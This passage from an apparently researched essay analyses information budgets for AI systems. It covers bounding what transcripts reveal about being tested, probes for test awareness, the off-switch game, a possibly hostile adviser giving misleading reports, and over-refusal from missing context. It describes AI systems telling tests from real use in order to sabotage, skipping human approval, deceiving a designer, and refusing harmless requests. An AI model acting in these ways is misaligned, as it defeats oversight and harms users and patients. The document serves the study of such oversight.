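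McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular estimator needs far fewer samples. Their own estimator works better for large values in practice, but it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

A budget of 0.1 bit is far below these limits, so a modest sample can show that a system has exceeded it. This requires only a lower bound, which developers can get by finding one way to extract the information. Showing that the system has stayed within the budget is harder, because it requires an upper bound that rules out every way of extracting more.

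Suppose developers collect a million transcripts, half of them from tests, and no two are alike. The transcripts might contain no information about which are tests, in which case the mutual information is zero. Or an unknown rule might determine exactly which are tests, for example by scrambling the text with a secret key and checking whether the result is odd or even, in which case the mutual information is one bit. Because nobody knows the rule and no transcript repeats, the sample looks the same in both cases. A method that has to be right in both can only give an upper bound of one bit, which the developers knew before they collected any transcripts.

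Developers can do better if they know how the signal is generated. With the hard limit described above, they know the noise and can calculate the divergence for each context exactly. For a signal of one number, the divergence always lies between 0 and 0.72 bits. With 99% confidence, an average over 10,000 random contexts is within about 0.01 bits of the true average, which is an upper bound on the mutual information. This bound holds only for contexts like those in the sample.

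It also helps to ask about a few outcomes instead of whole texts. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen real sessions and find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that the rate of sabotage is below 0.1%. If tests and real sessions are equally common and there is no sabotage in tests either, whether sabotage occurs carries less than about 0.0005 bits about S. This assumes that the reviewers recognise sabotage when they see it and that the agent cannot tell which sessions they will examine.

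### Probing a model's internal states

Developers can also check whether a model has worked out S by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict S from the model's internal activations. They train the probe on sessions where they know S, then check it on sessions it has not seen. If tests and real use are equally likely and the probe is right 89% of the time, the activations carry at least half a bit of information about S. The linear probes mentioned earlier, which separated test prompts from real ones, are an example.

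A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, because activations reflect many features of the input that may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Developers could test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations that the probe relies on and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

A failed probe shows even less, because a probe gives only a lower bound, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of information. The simplest explanation is that the probe is too weak. A linear probe, for example, adds up separate evidence from each part of the network, so it misses a clue that lies only in a combination, like the task number and server name described earlier, even though later layers could still combine the two.

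The developers may also probe the wrong part of the model, or probe it at the wrong time. A model that has not inferred S when its activations are recorded may still infer it several steps later, when S first matters, because the clues are still in its context.

Rare clues are hard to detect even with a perfect probe. If 1% of sessions contain an unmistakable clue and the rest contain none, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%. On 1,000 sessions, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, which hides the half-point gain over guessing. The developers would need about 40,000 sessions to detect it. An agent that acts only when certain could still act in 1% of sessions.

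### Agents that choose their own queries

An agent that can search or call tools chooses what to find out, which makes it more like the agents in rational inattention models. The designer still does not know the agent's payoffs and so cannot use the choice formula to predict its choices. But the agent can now use its limited bits to learn whatever is most useful to it, so the designer should plan for harm up to the ceiling V(κ).

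A system that checks each answer separately can still let too much information through. FIDES has a feature that comes close to an information budget. A separate model reads a hidden document and returns only a yes or a no, and a policy may let the agent act on the answer because it carries at most one bit. FIDES labels the answer with its type, and when two items combine, the result takes the larger of their types. Twenty yes/no answers together therefore have the same label as one, even though they can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one person from a million.

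The designer therefore needs a running total for each session. Every query adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies, and the software refuses further queries when the total reaches the limit. Error messages and refusals count as replies, so a yes/no tool that sometimes fails has three possible replies and can carry up to 1.58 bits. If the agent can see how long a reply takes, the delay may carry additional information.

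The limit has to apply to each session separately, because an average limit of 0.1 bit would let an agent learn a whole bit in one session out of ten. Penalizing queries has a similar weakness, since the agent still acquires the most information when the stakes are highest, which for a saboteur means the sessions where it could do the most damage.

Searches are easier to limit if they run on a stored copy of the web. If developers make the copy before choosing at random which sessions will be tests, the copy cannot contain the result of that choice, and the agent will not find it there however many searches it runs. Like the list of code names, the copy may still help the agent interpret clues in its context, by describing what the developers' tests usually look like.

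## When withholding information makes behaviour worse

Even an information budget that works as intended can make a system behave worse. A system that lacks a fact it needs makes more mistakes and may also become more likely to act without asking anyone. How much this should worry a designer depends on whether the system shares the designer's goals.

### An assistant with the same goals as the human

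In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether to allow the action. The AI and the human want the same outcome, and the human knows everything the AI knows. The AI loses nothing by waiting, because a rational human will allow the action whenever it is worth taking.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which later appeared at the AAAI-25 conference, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They keep the other favourable assumptions: the human and the AI share a payoff, the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and there is only one decision to make.

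In their main example, a human wants to delete some files with the AI's help. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

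| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. The human can't see the code, so on version 1.0 running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human approves. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

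Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and nothing on version 1.0, where the human refuses, so it averages 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and no other combination of strategies does as well. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused for fear of a crash that only modern code causes.

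An AI whose goals exactly match the human's therefore has a reason to bypass the off switch. If the AI can tell the human which code it has, that reason disappears. The AI can then always wait, and the average payoff rises to 2.

### Less information and less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without loss if its information is a garbling of the human's, and that it never needs to wait if the human's information is a garbling of its own. They also found an example where taking information away from the AI makes it wait less often, although these two results suggest it would wait more often.

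A programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and knows which. The program has few, some or many bugs, with equal probability, and only the AI can see how many. The AI can try to fix them all, but it sometimes introduces new ones.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the AI asks for permission, a novice always approves. An expert who doesn't know how many bugs there are refuses, because the expected loss from approving is 1.

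The expert's refusal prevents a loss of 4 when there are few bugs and a loss of 1 when there are some, so the AI waits in both cases. When there are many bugs, a refusal would prevent a gain of 2, so the AI goes ahead without asking. The AI makes every worthwhile fix and no harmful ones, for an average payoff of 11/6.

Suppose the AI can now see only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. When there are more than a few, an expert's refusal is equally likely to prevent a loss of 1 or to give up a gain of 2. Refusals then do more harm than good on average, so the AI doesn't ask. It waits in a third of all cases instead of two-thirds. The average payoff falls to 5/3, because the AI goes ahead for experts with some bugs, who lose 1.

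There are other ways to restrict what this AI sees, and the table below compares four. An added column covers an AI that wants the lowest possible payoff and can disable the off switch. In that case, novices still approve and experts still refuse.

| What the AI can tell apart | Bits about the number of bugs | How often a helpful AI waits | Payoff with a helpful AI | Payoff with a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
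| Few, some or many | 1.58 | 2/3 | 1.83 | −0.33 |
| Few, or more than a few | 0.92 | 1/3 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| Many, or fewer than many | 0.92 | 2/3 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | Always | 1.50 | 0 |

Both of the middle rows use 0.92 bits, so a budget of one bit would allow either. Telling the AI whether there are few bugs halves how often a helpful AI waits, and lets a hostile one do as much damage as before. Telling it whether there are many bugs doesn't make a helpful AI behave any worse, and prevents a hostile one from picking out the cases in which going ahead does harm on average.

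Shrinking the information budget can also make the AI defer less before it defers more. The share of cases in which it defers can fall from two-thirds to one-third, then rise to 100% once it receives no information.

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can also defer less when the human is able to tell it less, or even when the human learns more. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the AI always waits for a human who knows only the first digit of the version number, but waits only half the time for a human who knows the full number.

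### How far the shared goals matter

In these examples, an AI that doesn't ask is doing what is best for the human, given what each of them can see. Garber and colleagues also use a theorem that extends Blackwell's result to teams. It implies that taking information from an AI that shares the human's goals can never raise the best payoff the human and AI can achieve together. A designer who was sure the goals were shared would have no reason to impose a budget.

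The examples matter to a designer who isn't sure whether an AI is hostile or helpful, because a budget meant to guard against a hostile AI can make a helpful one harder to stop. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, so an AI that skips approval to raise the payoff may do something its users would object to. They don't know how often cases like the programmer's arise in practice.

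A designer could also restore deference by changing what the AI values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that adding a small set of objectives is enough to make an AI accept correction in an adapted version of this game. This solution works only if the designer can give the AI those objectives, and information budgets are mainly meant for designers who doubt they can.

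### An adviser that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops the assumption that the AI shares the designer's goals. A designer must decide which patients to treat, and can show an AI an extra attribute of each patient, such as diet or recent travel. The AI is either aligned with the designer or tries to minimise the designer's payoff. The designer earns 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient.

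The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but not how the new attribute relates to that need. This is the main difference from information design, where the sender knows what each signal means. The AI reports how common the need is among patients with and without the attribute. The designer checks that these figures are consistent with the known overall share, then treats every subgroup in which, by the AI's figures, at least half the patients need treatment.

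Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats everyone in that group and earns 0.4 per patient.

In the worst case, the smaller group again consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in it does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

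The worst case is pessimistic because it requires both a hostile AI and an attribute that such an AI can fully exploit. The best case is equally optimistic. A designer can weigh the two against each other, for example by weighting the worst case by the probability that the AI is hostile.

### Trust, distrust and hedge points

Each choice of attribute gives the designer a best case and a worst case. Fudenberg and Liang ask which pairs are worth considering, meaning that no other choice improves one without making the other worse. When 40% of patients need treatment, three choices matter most:

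| Choice | What the attribute does | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Separates just under 20% of patients | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Trust | Separates 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.6 |

At the distrust point, the designer relies only on past data and in this case treats nobody. At the trust point, an aligned AI can identify everyone who needs treatment.

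The hedge point depends on how much the AI can lie. To get a group treated, the AI must claim that at least half of its members need treatment. If 40% of patients need treatment, the AI can make that claim only about a group that contains at most 80% of patients. An attribute that separates slightly less than 20% of patients leaves more than 80% in the larger group, so the AI can never get that group treated.

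With these numbers, a designer who puts less than a third of the weight on the worst case should choose trust. A designer who puts between a third and a half on it should hedge, and one who puts more than half on it should tell the AI nothing.

If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, there is no separate hedge point. Every improvement in the best case then worsens the worst case by the same amount, so the designer chooses trust or distrust depending on which case has more weight.

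### Why bits do not measure exposure

An attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so it can provide at most 0.08 bits of information about who needs treatment. The harm it allows depends on how many patients need treatment.

If a quarter of patients need treatment, the AI cannot claim that half of the larger group do, because that would be more than a quarter of all patients. It can get only the 1% treated, so at most 1% of patients receive treatment they don't need.

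If half of all patients need treatment, the AI can claim that 50.5% of the larger group need it and that nobody in the smaller group does. The designer then treats the whole larger group, which is 99% of all patients. At least 49% of all patients need the treatment they get, but up to 50% are treated without needing it. The same attribute, with the same number of bits, therefore exposes 50 times as many patients to wrongful treatment.

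In Fudenberg and Liang's scoring, the worst case is a loss of 0.01 in both situations, because each correct treatment cancels out a wrongful one. But a patient harmed by unnecessary surgery gets no benefit from another patient's successful operation, so a hospital may want to limit wrongful treatments separately.

A small increase in information can also more than double the possible loss. When 40% of patients need treatment, an attribute that separates 19% of patients from the rest has an entropy of 0.70 bits and a worst-case score of −0.19. An attribute that separates 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a worst-case score of −0.40, because the AI can now get the other 80% treated.

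The ceiling on harm from rational inattention, V(κ), gives no useful limit here. If a quarter of patients need treatment, an AI with no information could treat everybody and be wrong for 75% of patients. The designer's check against past data keeps the harm down to 1%.

That protection fails if the past data are wrong. Suppose a designer believes that half of patients need treatment when only a quarter do. A hostile AI can then use the same attribute to get 99% of patients treated, so about three-quarters of all patients would receive treatment they don't need.

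### Rare groups and one-sided limits

Fudenberg and Liang advise designers to reveal attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment, and to leave all other patients pooled. They derive this for a designer who can also limit how strongly an attribute may predict that need.

Suppose a quarter of patients need treatment and the designer gives equal weight to the best and worst cases. With an attribute that could mean anything, the possible gains and losses cancel out. The designer does better with an attribute that separates about 13% of patients from the rest, provided that at least 13% of every subgroup are sure to need treatment. The designer gains 0.134 in the best case, where everyone in the small group needs treatment, and loses 0.098 in the worst case, where only 13% of them do. Because some patients in every subgroup need treatment, the attribute can provide conclusive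 evidence for treating someone but not against it.

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer fix how many patients in each group receive treatment, while the AI chooses which ones. This removes the hedge point, because a hostile AI can no longer get a large group treated in place of a small one. In the earlier example, fixing the share at 40% improves the worst case at the trust point from −0.6 to −0.4. The revised advice omits rare groups but keeps the one-sided limit.

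Their example has a single group, in which treatment helps 4/9 of patients, and a designer who puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case:

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the inputs, 4/9 of patients treated | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| AI shut out, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment helps at least a third of every subgroup, 1/6 of patients treated | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

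Giving the AI every input hurts this designer, but giving it limited inputs is better than giving it none. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a designer should "control what the AI can be informative about", which involves more than reducing the amount of information it receives.

The limit works best in groups where close to half the patients benefit. The guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the group's average, so it offers little protection in a group where treatment helps only 10% of patients. Fudenberg and Liang compare patients aged 18 to 39, 40 to 75 and over 75, whose treatment success rates are 44%, 70% and 10%. As the designer becomes more cautious, they recommend withdrawing the AI from the oldest group first and the youngest last.

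All of this assumes the designer can find attributes whose predictive power has known limits. Fudenberg and Liang treat these limits as free choices and leave deriving them from real data to later work. The designer of an information budget faces a similar problem, because a sample of transcripts may not be enough to establish an upper bound on what transcripts reveal.

### The cost of missing context

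An AI may need the withheld facts to do its job, even when nobody suspects it of being hostile. Suppose 90% of the people who ask an assistant what dose of a drug is dangerous are carers or medical staff, and the other 10% intend to hurt somebody. If a helpful answer has a value of 1 and a harmful one has a value of −20, answering everyone has an average value of −1.1 per request. An assistant that can't tell these people apart should refuse them all, and 90% of its refusals will be needless. With reliable information about who is asking, it could help the 90% and refuse the rest.

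*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests eight models that read both images and text, with and without information about the user's background. All eight gave better answers on each of five safety measures when they knew the background. Without it, they scored only about 1 to 1.5 out of 5 on two of the measures, which assess how well an answer fits the user and how well it explains why the user's situation makes something in the picture dangerous. The models tended to fall back on stock advice, such as telling the user to consult a professional.

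Part of the gap is built into the measure, because a model that knows nothing about a user can hardly score well for fitting its answer to that user. The missing explanations are a more serious loss. Someone with a severe allergy, for example, needs to be told which ingredient in a photographed meal is dangerous. Newer systems have overtaken GPT-5, one of the models tested, but a better model would still have to learn about the allergy from somewhere.

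Developers can overlook this problem if their tests leave out the same information. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) finds that safety ratings differ depending on whether the evaluator knows the user's circumstances. Advice on losing weight quickly may look harmless to an evaluator who doesn't know that the user has an eating disorder.

Withholding information can also lead to needless refusals, which these two works do not count. The experiments by Patil and colleagues give some evidence of this, since agents that pooled their records of earlier questions completed more harmless tasks than agents that judged each questioner on their own. The two groups also differed in how they decided whether to answer, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

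More context does not always make a model safer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a profile of the user and found that most still did not adapt their answers well enough, although prompting them to reason step by step helped. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), personal details in a model's memory can also lead it to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For instance, a long record of innocent conversations about teaching chemistry might make a request for a dangerous recipe look like lesson preparation. Withholding the record would then make the model safer.

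### When the loss is worth accepting

Those who favour limiting information can reply that a better worst case justifies a known loss of usefulness. The programmer example supports this reply if the designer withholds everything. An AI that cannot see the number of bugs always waits, and the average payoff with a helpful AI falls from 1.83 to 1.50. A designer who values a dependable off switch at more than a third of a point should accept that loss. Withholding only part of the information can be worse than withholding none, because it may reduce both the payoff and the AI's deference.

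Fudenberg and Liang's model supports the reply when the designer puts enough weight on the worst case. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the designer cannot limit what an attribute predicts, telling the AI nothing is best once the worst case has more than half the weight. If the designer can set such limits, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and a partial restriction does better than full information or none when the weight is between three-eighths and two-thirds. A designer who worries about a hostile AI, but does not think it very likely, therefore has good reason to look for a one-sided limit before withholding all information.

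The reply also depends on what the withheld fact is for. An assistant cannot give good advice about a drug without knowing the patient's other medicines, but it can usually repair a program without knowing whether the session is a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that hiding whether a task is a test can also have benefits. In its model, the AI may be misaligned, and the designer cannot punish it or restrict its options, but can only run tests and prevent the AI from remembering whether it is in one.

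An AI that cannot tell tests from real use has to treat them alike. If it sabotages 5% of its tasks, 100 tests will expose it more than 99% of the time. If it behaves well to avoid being caught, it also behaves well in real use. Fudenberg and Liang note that with enough tests, the designer in this model can achieve the best possible outcome.

An agent that isn't told a hospital's records are real may think they might be part of a simulation, and be less careful with them. Developers can check for this by telling the agent in some trials that the records are real, telling it nothing in others, and comparing its error rates.
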